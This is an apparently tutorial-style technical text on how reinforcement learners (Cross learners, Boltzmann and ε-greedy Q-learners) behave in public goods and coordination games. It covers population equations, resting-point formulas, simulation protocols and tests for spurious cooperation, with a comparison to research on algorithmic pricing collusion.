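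Lahkar and Seymour (2013), in *Reinforcement learning in population games*, had already derived a continuity equation for Cross learners, which reduces to the ordinary replicator equation when all agents start with the same probability of cooperating. Hu and colleagues derived a version that covers many learning rules. In their general theorem, x stands for whatever quantities the agent updates. For a Q-learner, these are its Q-values rather than its probability of cooperating, because two Q-learners with the same probability today can have different ones tomorrow (Hu, Leung and colleagues, 2022, *The Dynamics of Q-learning in Population Games*).

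The theorem assumes that the population is large enough for a smooth curve to describe it, and that all agents use the same rule with the same settings, such as the step size. Hu and colleagues therefore warn against applying the theorem to mixed or structured populations.

The theorem also requires that agents with the same x receive the same reward. Cross learners do not meet this condition exactly, because two agents with x = 0.5 may choose different actions. When half the population cooperates, one would then earn 0.25 and the other 0.75. The Cross-learning version therefore gives every agent the average update for its x. Agents that start with the same x keep the same x in the equation, but in a simulation their values gradually drift apart, though only slightly if the steps are small.

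### Why the linear game is easy to solve

Because the gain from defecting is constant in the linear game, the rate at which each agent's x changes depends only on that agent's x. The equations are no longer coupled, and the odds formula gives each agent's exact x at any later time. On a log-odds scale, all agents move toward defection at the same speed, so the distribution shifts without changing shape. A programmer can use this case to check a solver for the continuity equation.

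The starting distribution still affects how quickly cooperation disappears. These figures for the large-population game come from applying the odds formula to each agent and averaging.

| Starting probabilities of cooperating | Share cooperating at the start | After 5 time units | After 10 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 50% | 7.6% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 50% | 15% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
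| Half at 0.1, half at 0.9 | 50% | 22% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| All at 0.99 | 99% | 89% | 40% | 5.2% |

In the first three populations, half the agents cooperate at the start, but cooperation declines more slowly when the agents have different probabilities of cooperating. The average probability m falls at a rate equal to the gain from defecting times [m(1 − m) − V], where V is the variance of the agents' probabilities. When all agents are at one half, V is zero and the initial rate is 0.125 per time unit. When half are at 0.1 and half at 0.9, V is 0.16 and the initial rate is 0.045. Hu and colleagues also conclude from their equation that a population changes faster when more of its agents are undecided.

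Short experiments can mislead, as the last row shows. With a step size of 0.01, five time units are 500 rounds. An experimenter who stopped there would record 89% cooperation, even though every agent was steadily learning to defect.

Hu and colleagues solved their equation for this game from four starting distributions, one of which was a bell curve centred on one half, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and cut off at 0 and 1. The population converged on defection, but the density changed in qualitatively different ways depending on the starting distribution. The falling log-odds explain how this can happen. Most agents in the bell curve start between 0.3 and 0.7, and after five time units they have bunched together between 0.03 and 0.16. Agents that start between 0.95 and 0.99 spread out at first, ranging from 0.16 to 0.50 after 9.2 time units, and only later bunch together.

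Hu and colleagues tested the theory with 100 simulations of 1,000 agents each, using the same bell curve and a step size of 0.01. The simulated average probability of defecting closely followed the equation's. This supports the predicted speed of the decline and suggests that 1,000 agents are enough for a theory that assumes infinitely many. It is a weaker test of the density, because they compared only averages. Individual agents' chance movements largely cancel out in an average over 1,000 agents, so the averages could agree even if the agents were more scattered than the equation allows. Q-learners in the same game levelled off at about 70% defection.

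The researchers also tested a game in which the agents' equations remain coupled. Each agent chooses between a Mac and a Windows computer, and each system becomes more useful as more people use it. If ψ is now the share of Mac users, a Mac pays 0.5 + 1.5ψ and Windows pays 1.5(1 − ψ), so a Mac is the better choice when more than a third of the population uses one. Cross learners all ended up with Macs when about half used them at the start, and all with Windows when about 28% did. Lahkar and Seymour found that in coordination games with three actions, the variance of the starting distribution, as well as its average, can determine which equilibrium the population reaches.

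### Agents that never change

If x is exactly 1, the agent always cooperates and never learns what reward defection brings. Its rewards can't raise its probability of cooperating any further, so x stays at 1. If x is exactly 0, the agent never cooperates, and x stays at 0. A population in which every agent has x = 0 or x = 1 therefore never changes, as Hu and colleagues point out, whatever the share of agents at each value. This means that Cross learners who all start with x = 1 will keep cooperating indefinitely.

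Any of these mixed states that contains cooperators is unstable and is not evidence that the agents have learned to cooperate. If a permanent cooperator's probability of cooperating moves from 1 to 0.99, its odds of cooperating begin to fall by the usual factor of e^(−0.5t), and the probability reaches 1% after about 18.4 time units. By contrast, an agent whose probability moves from 0 to 0.01 drifts back toward 0. Universal defection is the only one of these states that is stable under small changes to every agent's probability.

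Under the replicator equation, an agent whose probability of cooperating starts strictly between 0 and 1 approaches 0 or 1 but never reaches either. In a simulation with larger steps, a streak of lucky rewards can push a learner so close to permanent cooperation that it stays there until the simulation ends.

### Rewards outside the range from 0 to 1

Cross's rule with a step size of 1 requires rewards between 0 and 1. Rewards in the large-population game can fall outside this range, since a lone defector among cooperators earns about 1.5 and a lone cooperator among defectors earns about −0.5. Hu and colleagues multiply every update by 0.01, which solves the problem for high rewards but leaves a small one for negative rewards. When almost everyone defects, an agent that cooperates lowers its x by about 0.005. If x was already below 0.005, it becomes negative, which is not a valid probability.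 A program then has to reset x, and if it resets x to zero, the agent can never cooperate again. At a step size of 0.01 this hardly affects the result, because such an agent was already defecting more than 99.5% of the time. At a step size of 1, the same update would make x negative for any agent whose x was below one third.

The alternative is to rescale the rewards to between 0 and 1 by adding 0.5 to each and dividing by 2. The added constant cancels out of d − c, so it doesn't affect the average change in x, but it makes individual updates larger and hence noisier. Dividing by 2 halves the gain from defecting to 0.25, which doubles the time x takes to fall from 50% to 1%, to 18.4 units.

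Rescaling rewards can greatly slow learning in larger groups. In a group of five with a multiplier of 3, rewards run from −0.4 to 2.4. Rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 reduces the advantage of defecting from 0.4 to about 0.14, and a Cross learner with a step size of 0.01 needs about 3,200 rounds to reduce its probability of cooperating to 1%. In a group of 300 with the same per-capita return of 0.6, rewards run up to 179.4, the rescaled advantage is about 0.002, and the learner needs about 207,000 rounds. If the multiplier stays at 3 in the group of 300, the learner needs about 1,850 rounds.

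## Why Q-learners that keep exploring retain some cooperation

Cross learners in the large-population game end up defecting almost all the time. When Hu and colleagues ran Q-learners in the same game, defection levelled off at around 70%, even though universal defection is the only equilibrium. The remaining cooperation comes from how the agents turn Q-values into choices, and one can calculate how much of it to expect. It doesn't show that the agents partly learned to cooperate.

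### Where the Q-values come to rest

After each round, a stateless Q-learner moves the Q-value of the action it took, Q(C) for cooperating or Q(D) for defecting, part of the way toward the reward it received. With Boltzmann exploration, it then defects with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β[Q(D) − Q(C)])).

Only the difference between the two Q-values affects its choice. A Q-value stops changing once it equals the reward that its action brings. If a share ψ of the population cooperates, this happens at Q(D) = 1.5ψ and Q(C) = 1.5ψ − 0.5. The difference is the gain from defecting, g, so at rest

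probability of defecting = 1/(1 + e^(−βg)).

Hu and colleagues give an exploration "temperature" of 2 in their paper's appendix. Most authors divide the Q-values by the temperature, so a higher temperature means more exploration. Hu and colleagues multiply the Q-values by it, so their temperature is actually the inverse temperature β. With g = 0.5 and β = 2, the formula gives 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73% defection. If 2 were an ordinary temperature, β would be 0.5 and the formula would give only 56%. For exactly 70%, β would have to be about 1.7.

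The difference between 73% and "around 0.7" could be rounding, or the simulations may have stopped a little early. Hu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.05. The starting Q-values for both actions centred on 0.5, halfway between the highest and lowest possible rewards, with a standard deviation of 0.4. If all agents started with both Q-values at exactly 0.5, they would take about 130 rounds to reach 70% defection and about 240 to reach 72%. Defection rises slowly because an agent corrects its estimate for cooperation only when it cooperates, which it does less and less often.

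At the resting point, Q(D) is about 0.40 and Q(C) is about −0.10. Every agent therefore values defection more highly, but each still cooperates in about 27% of rounds, with no separate group of committed cooperators. Since the average reward in this game equals the share of cooperators, each agent earns about 0.27 per round, compared with 1 if everyone cooperated.

### What determines how much cooperation survives

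The formula contains only β and g. This table applies it to three linear games from earlier sections and gives the share of cooperative choices at rest.

| Inverse temperature (β) | Per-capita return 0.9 (g = 0.1) | Five players, multiplier 3 (g = 0.4) | Large population (g = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 48% | 40% | 38% |
| 2 | 45% | 31% | 27% |
| 5 | 38% | 12% | 8% |
| 10 | 27% | 2% | 0.7% |

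In small groups, these figures depend on a low learning rate, which makes each Q-value an average over many rounds. At a higher rate, swings in reward caused by other players can push the Q-values far from their resting points. Mintz and Fu recorded 85% cooperation at some settings of the game in the first column, where the formula gives 45%, so exploration alone cannot explain their result.

The amount the group would gain from cooperating does not affect how often the agents cooperate. If a defector in the large population earned 3ψ instead of 1.5ψ, and a cooperator earned 3ψ − 0.5, everyone would earn 2.5 under full cooperation. But g would still be 0.5, and the agents would still cooperate 27% of the time at β = 2. Group size affects cooperation only by changing g. With a multiplier of 3, enlarging the group from 5 to 300 players raises g from 0.4 to 0.99 and reduces cooperation at β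 = 2 from 31% to 12%. If the per-capita return is instead fixed at 0.6, cooperation stays at 31% in groups of any size.

Cooperation also depends on the units of reward, even though changing them doesn't affect the dilemma. Doubling every reward in the large-population game doubles g to 1, and cooperation at β = 2 falls to 12%. Rescaling the rewards to the range from 0 to 1, as one might do for Cross learners, halves g to 0.25 and raises cooperation to 38%. A published value of β is therefore hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards, and an experimenter who rescales the rewards should adjust β to keep βg the same.

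### Exploring at a fixed rate

An ε-greedy agent that has learned to prefer defection still cooperates with probability ε/2, whether g is 0.5 or 0.1. Such an agent would need an ε of 0.54 to cooperate 27% of the time, as Hu and colleagues' agents did. Two experiments that differ only in how their agents explore can therefore produce very different levels of cooperation, even if the agents value defection equally.

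The ε/2 figure assumes that the agents do learn to prefer defection. Geng and colleagues prove that defection is the only stable result in which each agent's preferred action is its best response to the others. But they also show that two ε-greedy learners can get stuck near a tie between their Q-values. They study a game in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b, and the tie can persist when

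ε < 1 − √(c/b).

The two-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5 has the same form, with c = 0.25 and b = 0.75. The condition is then ε < 0.42, and most exploration rates that researchers use satisfy it.

The tie can arise when both agents prefer cooperation and have identical Q-values. Their occasional exploratory defections bring high payoffs, so Q(D) rises until it passes Q(C). Both agents then switch to defection together and earn almost nothing. They now update Q(D) in nearly every round, so it quickly drops back below Q(C), and they return to cooperation. At ε = 0.1, Geng and colleagues' formula implies that these agents would cooperate about 92% of the time. Agents reach this state only if their initial Q-values are high enough. The calculation also assumes that the agents' Q-values remain identical, but random choices in a real simulation would make them differ. Geng and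 colleagues call this state a pseudo-equilibrium and attribute it to insufficient exploration, since defection is still the better action throughout. More exploration reduces cooperation here, but increases it among agents that already prefer defection.

### Quantal response equilibrium

The resting point of Boltzmann Q-learners is what economists call a quantal response equilibrium. Each player chooses every action with a probability that depends on its expected reward, given that all the others choose in the same way. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard version, in which the probability is proportional to e^(reward/T) and the exploration rate T is the ordinary temperature, or 1/β. As T approaches zero, players almost always take the better action and the result approaches a Nash equilibrium. As T grows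 without limit, they choose at random.

Each player in a quantal response equilibrium could earn more by always taking the best action, and Hussain and colleagues derive a formula for how much more. In the large-population game at T = 0.5, the difference is 0.13 per round, because an agent cooperates in 27% of rounds and would earn 0.5 more in each of them by defecting. In this sense the agents are fairly close to the Nash equilibrium. Hussain and colleagues also propose a way of choosing exploration rates that brings learners closer still while keeping their behaviour stable. In this public goods game, moving closer to the Nash equilibrium would reduce everyone's average reward from 0.27 toward 0.

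The linear game has just one quantal response equilibrium at any temperature, because g does not depend on what the others do. Other games can have several. In Hu and colleagues' game of choosing between Mac and Windows computers, a start at about 28% Mac users led Cross learners to Windows. Q-learners with a similar start all switched to Macs, and Hu and colleagues concluded that Q-learning was less sensitive to starting conditions. The resting-point condition suggests that this depends on β. With a share ψ of Mac users, the difference in reward is 3ψ − 1, so a resting point must satisfy

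ψ = 1/(1 + e^(−β(3ψ − 1))).

At β = 2, the value in the experiment, the only solution is about 98% Mac users. At β = 5, where agents explore less, a population could also settle at a solution with fewer than 1% Mac users. Heavy exploration therefore removed the Windows outcome in the experiment. The same calculation can show whether a threshold public goods game still has both a cooperative and an uncooperative outcome at a given β.

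With many players, learning is also not generally guaranteed to converge. Hussain and colleagues cite evidence that when agents explore little, chaotic behaviour becomes more common as the number of agents grows. They prove that when each agent plays two-player games with its neighbours on a network, enough exploration leads the agents to a single quantal response equilibrium. The amount of exploration required can depend on the number of neighbours and not on the total number of agents.

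### Why the replicator equation misdescribes Q-learning

Many studies model Boltzmann Q-learning with an extended replicator equation, which adds a term for exploration to the one that Cross learners follow. If x is the probability of cooperating, this equation makes the log-odds of cooperating, ln[x/(1 − x)], change at the rate

−α × (βg + ln[x/(1 − x)]).

The log-odds stop changing when they equal −βg, the resting point already derived. The equation therefore gives the right final level of cooperation in the linear game. Hu and colleagues (2022) argue that it can give the wrong speed of learning in large populations and, in other games, the wrong outcome.

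One of their objections is that the replicator equation tracks only each agent's choice probabilities. Suppose two agents have a learning rate of 0.1 and β = 3. One has both Q-values at 0.5 and the other has both at 4, so each defects with probability 0.5 and the equation treats them as identical. If both defect and earn 0.75, the first agent's Q(D) rises to 0.525 and its probability of defecting rises to 52%. The second agent's Q(D) falls to 3.675, because 0.75 is below its previous estimate of 4, and its probability of defecting drops to 27%.

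Hu and colleagues also object that the replicator equation implicitly assumes an agent updates the Q-values of all its actions in every round, whereas a standard Q-learner updates only the Q-value of the action it took. In the settings of the 2020 experiment, with both Q-values starting at 0.5, the equation predicts that defection will reach 70% after about 38 rounds. Correcting for this difference raises the prediction to about 130 rounds.

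The equation is accurate if agents play many rounds before each update, or if they use a variant called frequency-adjusted Q-learning, which compensates for the rarer updates of less popular actions. For standard Q-learners, Hu and colleagues use a continuity equation for pairs of Q-values, in which each Q-value moves at a speed of

α × (probability of taking the action) × (reward − Q-value).

The middle factor accounts for the rounds in which the agent takes the other action. If all agents start with the same Q-values, the model reduces to one ordinary equation per action. Solving these equations gives the 130-round figure.

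Hu and colleagues compared both models with averages over 100 simulations of 1,000 agents. In the public goods game, with every agent starting from Q-values of 4, the replicator equation got the speed noticeably wrong. It did worse in a version of the computer game whose payoffs changed partway through. It predicted that the population would quickly adopt one system, but all 100 simulations converged on the other. In a version with fixed payoffs, about 25% of agents chose a Mac at first, above the 20% needed to make it the better choice. The share of Mac users still fell for about 50 rounds before rising. Only the new model reproduced this dip. Hu and colleagues used their model to trace the dip to a high β, and the dip disappeared when they lowered β in the simulations.

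Their model needs at least hundreds of agents and a smooth distribution of starting Q-values. They warn that it may be inaccurate for a few dozen agents, so it is a poor guide to how a single group of five would behave.

### Later population models

Geng, Barfuss and Chen extend these models to networks in *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games*. Each connected pair of agents plays a two-player game that can switch between a richer and a poorer state. Their equations track both Q-values and game states, and include a term for random fluctuations, which the continuity equation leaves out. When the learning rate is small, the mix of game states settles almost immediately while the Q-values are still changing slowly, which let them simplify the equations. In their simulations, defection gave a higher immediate payoff in both states, but cooperation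 emerged if mutual cooperation tended to lead to the richer state and agents gave enough weight to future rewards. It did not emerge when both states had the same payoffs. Where cooperation did emerge, it had a higher Q-value than defection, unlike the leftover cooperation of Hu and colleagues' agents.

Wang, Hua and Liu (2026), in *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback*, add a resource that the whole population shares. Cooperation builds it up, defection depletes it, and its level changes the payoffs. When a richer resource made cooperation more rewarding, the outcome depended on the starting point, and populations that began with little cooperation and a low resource stayed that way. A resource that responded very quickly to low initial cooperation could run out in the first round, before the agents had time to learn.

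Wang and colleagues also ran a prisoner's dilemma with fixed payoffs as a baseline. Two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. The gain from defecting is 1 + ψ, so it increases with the share of cooperators, ψ. At β = 2, the value they used, the resting-point formula gives about 10% cooperation. A small amount of cooperation also persisted in their simulations, although the agents valued defection more highly. In a companion game that reverses the roles of the two actions, the formula gives only 2% defection. Agents choose the worse action less often in that game because the better action has a larger advantage when most agents cooperate.

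Wang and colleagues' model replaces each agent's actual neighbours with the population average, so it cannot represent clusters of cooperators. On four kinds of network, its predicted share of cooperators was typically off by about one percentage point, and the error generally fell as the population and the number of neighbours grew.

### When exploration itself evolves

All these models fix the amount of exploration in advance, but Mintz and Fu let it evolve. In their simulations, each agent has a small chance of dying in every round. With a death probability of 1%, for example, an agent has 100 rounds on average to learn. When an agent dies, the offspring of another replaces it, and agents with higher average payoffs are more likely to be the parent. Offspring can differ slightly from their parent in temperature T.

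Because these simulations are noisy, Mintz and Fu also used a mathematical model. One agent with a new temperature joins a group in which everyone else has the old one. All agents start by cooperating half the time and learn until their behaviour settles. The new temperature spreads if the agent with it earns more than a member of a group in which everyone has the old temperature.

In the linear public goods game, an agent with a lower temperature cooperates less without changing how the others behave, because their gain from defecting stays the same. In the group of five with a multiplier of 3, agents cooperate 31% of the time at T = 0.5 and 12% at T = 0.2. A newcomer with T = 0.2 therefore earns 0.4 × 0.19, or about 0.08, more per round than it would at T = 0.5. A slightly lower temperature is always an advantage, so selection keeps reducing exploration, and the cooperation that depended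 on it disappears.

Mintz and Fu studied three-player games in which contributing costs 1 and each player receives a reward f(k) when k players contribute. For a given maximum f(3), they considered every reward function that never falls as k rises. Starting from T = 0.05, they introduced learners with slightly higher temperatures, up to 1, for as long as the newcomers earned more. When the maximum reward was above 3, the temperature rose if f(2) exceeded a threshold that depended on the maximum. When the maximum was lower, selection mostly favoured less exploration. This second case includes the linear dilemma, where f(3) equals the multiplier, which must be below 3. In some other games, selection led to an intermediate temperature.

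Selection can favour agents that choose the worse action more often. For example, when the rewards for zero to three contributors are [0, 5, 9.5, 10], contributing is the better action unless both other players already contribute. If all three players have T = 0.05, each contributes about 92% of the time and earns about 8.9. If one has T = 0.1 instead, it contributes slightly less often than the others at first, which makes contributing more worthwhile for them. Once they contribute nearly always, the third player does better by defecting, so it becomes a free rider and earns about 9.5. This is possible because f(2) is high, meaning that two contributors provide almost the whole benefit.

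Mintz and Fu also used simulations to estimate how likely a new temperature was to take over the population. The estimates generally supported the mathematical results, but limited computing power prevented further tests. The two approaches can disagree in some games. Suppose that each contribution of 1 returns 1.1 to every member of a group, so that contributing is dominant. If one agent has T = 0.1 and the rest of its group has T = 0.5, it contributes 73% of the time and they contribute 55% of the time. It earns 0.018 more per round than it would at T = 0.5, so selection favours it in the mathematical model. But because every member receives the same share of the pool, it earns 0.18 less per round than the others in its group, who contribute less often. When members of one group compete to reproduce, as in the simulations, selection therefore works against it.

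Mintz and Fu present their threshold on f(2) as a conjecture. The mathematical model replaces each reward with its average over the others' possible choices, so agents with the same temperature always behave alike. In the simulations, their early choices often led such agents to behave differently. The model also assumes that agents live long enough for their payoff after learning to outweigh what they earned while learning. This assumption could matter a great deal in the linear game, where a Q-learner may need more than a hundred rounds to approach its resting point.

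## Running the simulation and checking whether cooperation was learned

Simulated Q-learners sometimes cooperate far more than the resting-point formula predicts. In a linear game between stateless agents, defecting always earns more, so the extra cooperation must come from inaccurate Q-values. These inaccuracies can last for thousands of rounds, and a high cooperation rate alone is not enough to detect them.

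### A basic run

These steps are for stateless Q-learners in the linear game. The figures are for a fixed group of five with a multiplier of 3.

1. Write down the payoffs, including the gain from defecting (0.4) and the range of rewards (−0.4 to 2.4). Also state whether rewards include the money each player starts with. Adding 1 to everyone's reward doesn't affect the dilemma, but it can affect what the agents learn.
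2. Decide who plays whom. Either the same five agents meet in every round, or the program draws groups from a larger population. In a fixed group, the agents keep affecting the same four others, so their errors can become correlated.
3. Set the starting Q-values. One neutral choice is to draw them at random between the lowest and highest payoff, as *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) does for the prisoner's dilemma. Q-values that include future rewards can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times as large, so that paper also multiplies the payoffs by one minus the discount factor.
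4. Choose a learning rate low enough for the noise in the rewards. Here that means about 0.1 or less.
5. Choose how the agents explore, and calculate how much cooperation to expect at rest: 31% with Boltzmann exploration at β = 2, or 5% with ε-greedy exploration at ε = 0.1. If exploration declines during the run, report the whole schedule.
6. Set the length. If an agent takes an action with probability p, that action's Q-value covers about 63% of the distance to its resting point in 1/(αp) rounds, and more than 99% in five times as many. At α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, an agent that prefers defection needs about 1,000 rounds to get an accurate value for cooperation. Run for several times longer than this, and save the share of cooperators in every round.
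7. Repeat the run with at least 20 or 30 random seeds, the numbers that determine the program's random choices. Agents in the same run affect one another, so each run counts as one observation, not five.

Published protocols vary. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) runs for 100,000 steps, averages over the last 5,000, and repeats this 20 times. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gradually reduces exploration during training, then turns learning off and measures cooperation for another 5,000 steps, with 30 seeds. The time agents need depends on the learning rate, the exploration rate and the payoffs, so neither length is right for every game.

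### Noise from the other players' choices

An agent's reward rises by r/N for each of the other players who cooperates. If each of the N − 1 others cooperates independently with probability p, the reward from a given action has a standard deviation of

σ = (r/N) × √[(N − 1)p(1 − p)].

Suppose the per-capita return is 0.6 and each of the other agents independently contributes one unit with probability 0.5. The standard deviation (σ) of the payoff an agent receives from the others' contributions is then 0.6 in a group of five and 2.1 in a group of 50. The agent gains 0.4 by defecting in either group.

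Suppose an agent tries each action n times and compares the average rewards. The standard error of the difference is σ√(2/n). For the gain from defecting, g, to be twice this standard error, the agent needs

n = 8σ²/g²

trials of each action. That is 18 trials in the group of five and about 220 in the group of 50.

| Game | Gain from defecting | Standard deviation of reward | Trials of each action | Highest suitable learning rate |
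|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 players, r/N = 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 18 | 0.1 |
| 50 players, r/N = 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 220 | 0.009 |
| 50 players, r = 3 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 1 | Any |
| 5 players, r/N = 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 648 | 0.003 |

Until an agent can tell the actions apart, it may choose each about half the time, so a cooperation rate near 50% early in a run can come from agents that have learned nothing. In large groups, this is a problem only if r/N stays the same as the group grows. If the multiplier r stays at 3 instead, each player's choice has less effect on the others' payoffs as the group grows, and in a group of 50 a single trial of each action is enough to tell them apart.

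The table includes the last column because a Q-learner with a fixed learning rate gradually forgets old rewards. Its Q-value is only as precise as an average over (2 − α)/α trials, which is 19 trials at α = 0.1. If half the others in the group of 50 kept cooperating, an agent with this learning rate would rank cooperation above defection about 28% of the time, however long the run. A lower learning rate reduces this error but requires a longer run. The noise also shrinks as cooperation declines, so when only 5% of the others cooperate, an agent in the group of five needs only four trials of each action.

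Other learning methods have the same difficulty. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) finds that when agents adjust their action probabilities directly, the variance of each agent's learning signal grows in proportion to the number of agents. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) tests a remedy in teams of language models that normally all receive the same reward. Some agents instead learned from an estimate of how the result would change without them. In teams of nine, this estimate had 9% as much noise as the shared reward, and agents using it did better in 24 of 30 comparisons. In teams of three, where the shared reward was less noisy, a similar lower-noise signal did not improve results.

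### An 85% cooperation rate where the formula gives 45%

Mintz and Fu ran five Boltzmann Q-learners in the game in the last row of the table, where the gain from defecting is 0.1. The temperature was 0.5, so the inverse temperature β was 2. They tried learning rates and discount factors between 0 and 1, and averaged across 100 runs the agents' probability of contributing after 500 rounds. With a high learning rate and a low discount factor, the average reached 85%, although it should have been 45% if the Q-values had settled.

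These agents had too few rounds to detect the gain from defecting. An agent needs to try each action 648 times to detect it, but even one that divided its 500 rounds equally would try each only 250 times. However, agents that could not tell the actions apart would cooperate about 50% of the time, so something must also have shifted their Q-values toward cooperation.

At β = 2, an agent cooperates 85% of the time if its Q-value for cooperation is 0.87 higher than its Q-value for defection. In an accurate agent, the Q-value for cooperation would be 0.1 lower than the Q-value for defection. Each additional cooperator among the others adds 0.9 to the reward, so an error of this size requires only that, by chance, an average of about one more of the others cooperated in the rounds when the agent cooperated than in the rounds when it defected.

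A high learning rate makes such coincidences common. At a learning rate of 1, each Q-value is the last reward that the action brought. For example, an agent might have earned 2.6 when it last cooperated, because three others also cooperated, and 1.8 when it last defected, because only two others cooperated. It will then cooperate with a probability of 83%.

The payoffs suggest why this would happen more often in favor of cooperation than defection. When all five agents cooperate, each earns 3.5 and its Q-value for cooperation stays high. An agent whose last defection earned 1.8 will then defect in only about 3% of rounds, so it rarely corrects that estimate. When all five defect, each earns 0. A lone cooperator earns −0.1, and an agent whose Q-values equal these two rewards still cooperates 45% of the time. The group would therefore leave universal defection faster than universal cooperation.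 This explanation is inferred, because Mintz and Fu plot only the probabilities of contributing, not the Q-values. They do warn that agents can "prematurely fix their strategy" when rewards are large relative to the temperature.

Agents can also get stuck cooperating at an ordinary learning rate. Suppose everyone is cooperating in a group of five with a multiplier of 3. One agent has an accurate Q-value of 2 for cooperation, but its Q-value for defection is 0.6, from a round when only one other player cooperated. Defecting would now earn 2.4. At a learning rate of 0.1, the agent must defect 15 times before defection has the higher Q-value. With ε-greedy exploration at ε = 0.1, this takes about 300 rounds. With Boltzmann exploration at β = 5, the first defection takes about 1,100 rounds on average and all 15 take about 2,000, if the others keep cooperating. If all five agents have similar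 Q-values, a 500-round run will usually show nearly full cooperation, although the resting level is 12%.

### Why the discount factor should not matter

Mintz and Fu's agents cooperated less when the discount factor was high, a further sign that their Q-values had not converged. For a stateless agent, the future-reward term is the same for both actions. Once the Q-values have converged, this term raises both by the same amount, so the difference between them is still the gain from defecting, whatever the discount factor.

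The discount factor can strongly affect behavior before the Q-values settle. Suppose the Q-values for cooperation and defection both start at 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and an agent defects first and keeps earning 1.8. Its Q-value for defection climbs toward 18, while its Q-value for cooperation stays at 0 because the agent never updates it. An agent that cooperated first could keep cooperating for the same reason. If changing the discount factor changes how often stateless agents cooperate, the run was usually too short. A high learning rate could also keep the Q-values fluctuating indefinitely, so the experimenter should repeat the run with more rounds and a lower learning rate.

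This reasoning does not apply to agents with states, because their current choice can affect the situation they face next. *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024) reports cooperation among such agents at low learning rates and high discount factors, the opposite of Mintz and Fu's result.

### The same dispute over pricing algorithms

Economists have a similar disagreement about algorithms that set prices. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that Q-learning firms in a simulated market settled on prices well above the competitive level. Keeping prices high corresponds to cooperation, and undercutting a rival corresponds to defection. The same group later called high prices genuine collusion if the firms sustain them by punishing price cuts, and spurious collusion if the firms have failed to discover that undercutting pays.

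Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied spurious cooperation in a two-player public goods game. Each player has $2 to keep or invest, and the multiplier is between 1 and 2. The agents were stateless ε-greedy Q-learners with ε = 0.1 and starting Q-values higher than any achievable return. After 80,000 rounds, agents defected when the multiplier was low and, when it was high, alternated between long spells of mutual cooperation and short spells of mutual defection. This pattern reflects the near-tie between Q-values that Geng and colleagues describe, and the two papers give the same condition for it. Banchio and Mantegazza's mathematical model assumes that both agents start with the same Q-values and learn in very small steps.

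Xu and Zhao (2024) proved in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* that this cooperation doesn't last for two stateless learners that explore at a fixed rate, as in the ε-greedy method. As the exploration rate approaches zero, the long-run share of time that the agents spend in mutual defection approaches one. Random events gradually make the agents' Q-values differ, and once they settle on defection, they rarely leave it.

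Agents can take a long time to learn to defect. Xu and Zhao reduced the exploration rate in the two-player public goods game from 0.1 to 0.00001 and lengthened the runs in proportion, from 100,000 rounds to a billion. Cooperation, which had appeared at multipliers close to 1, now appeared only from about 1.6. When they also cut the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.005, this threshold rose to about 1.8. The agents took longer to learn to defect when the gain from defecting was smaller, but given enough time they did so even at a multiplier of 1.87, where a player who defects against a cooperator earns only 7% more than by cooperating.

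The proof does not cover Boltzmann exploration, in which agents seldom try an action with a very low Q-value. In *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, Dolgopolov (2024) derived a formula that uses the learning rate and the payoffs to determine whether stateless learners end up cooperating or defecting. Under Boltzmann exploration, lasting cooperation is possible if the agents learn fast enough. Mintz and Fu's 85% also came from Boltzmann exploration and high learning rates, so it might persist in a much longer run. However, Dolgopolov's result is for two players whose exploration fades away, and it does not show what five players do at a constant temperature.

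Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, proved that firms whose Q-values all start at zero can lock in a high price. There is some chance that every firm charges the high price throughout the exploration phase. No firm then tries undercutting, and all keep the high price once exploration ends. The proof requires only that the price is profitable, so firms can lock in the competitive price in the same way. In the public goods game, universal defection earns exactly 0 unless the rewards include the money that players keep. If that money is excluded, agents whose Q-values start at zero get positive reinforcement when they all cooperate but none when they all defect.

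### Testing a high cooperation rate

The simplest test is to run the simulation for ten times as long. If cooperation is still falling at the end, the agents were still learning when the original figure was measured. If cooperation stays the same, the Q-values may have settled, or the agents may be stuck in a pattern that would take an even longer run to change. Lowering the learning rate can distinguish these two cases, as long as the run is lengthened in proportion.

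Reducing exploration removes the cooperation that comes from random choices. With ε-greedy agents, halving ε means doubling the number of rounds, since the agents try the less favoured action half as often. With Boltzmann agents, less exploration can also make lock-in worse, so more exploration is also worth testing. With more exploration, a locked-in group should cooperate less, moving toward the resting level. If the agents have memory, though, such a drop doesn't prove that the cooperation was an error. In *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), agents that remembered the last round could learn a stable cooperative strategy, but none did so at ε = 0.2. Very high exploration can also raise cooperation simply by making choices more random. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) found this effect in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price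 updating*, where the profits of simulated firms first fell and then rose as exploration increased.

Rerunning the simulation with different starting Q-values shows whether the result depends on them. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) finds the same pricing patterns when all starting values are reset to zero. Adding a constant c to every reward is an equivalent test for Q-learners, because it has the same effect on their choices as lowering every starting Q-value by c/(1 − γ). Neither change affects the gain from defecting, so neither should affect cooperation once learning has settled.

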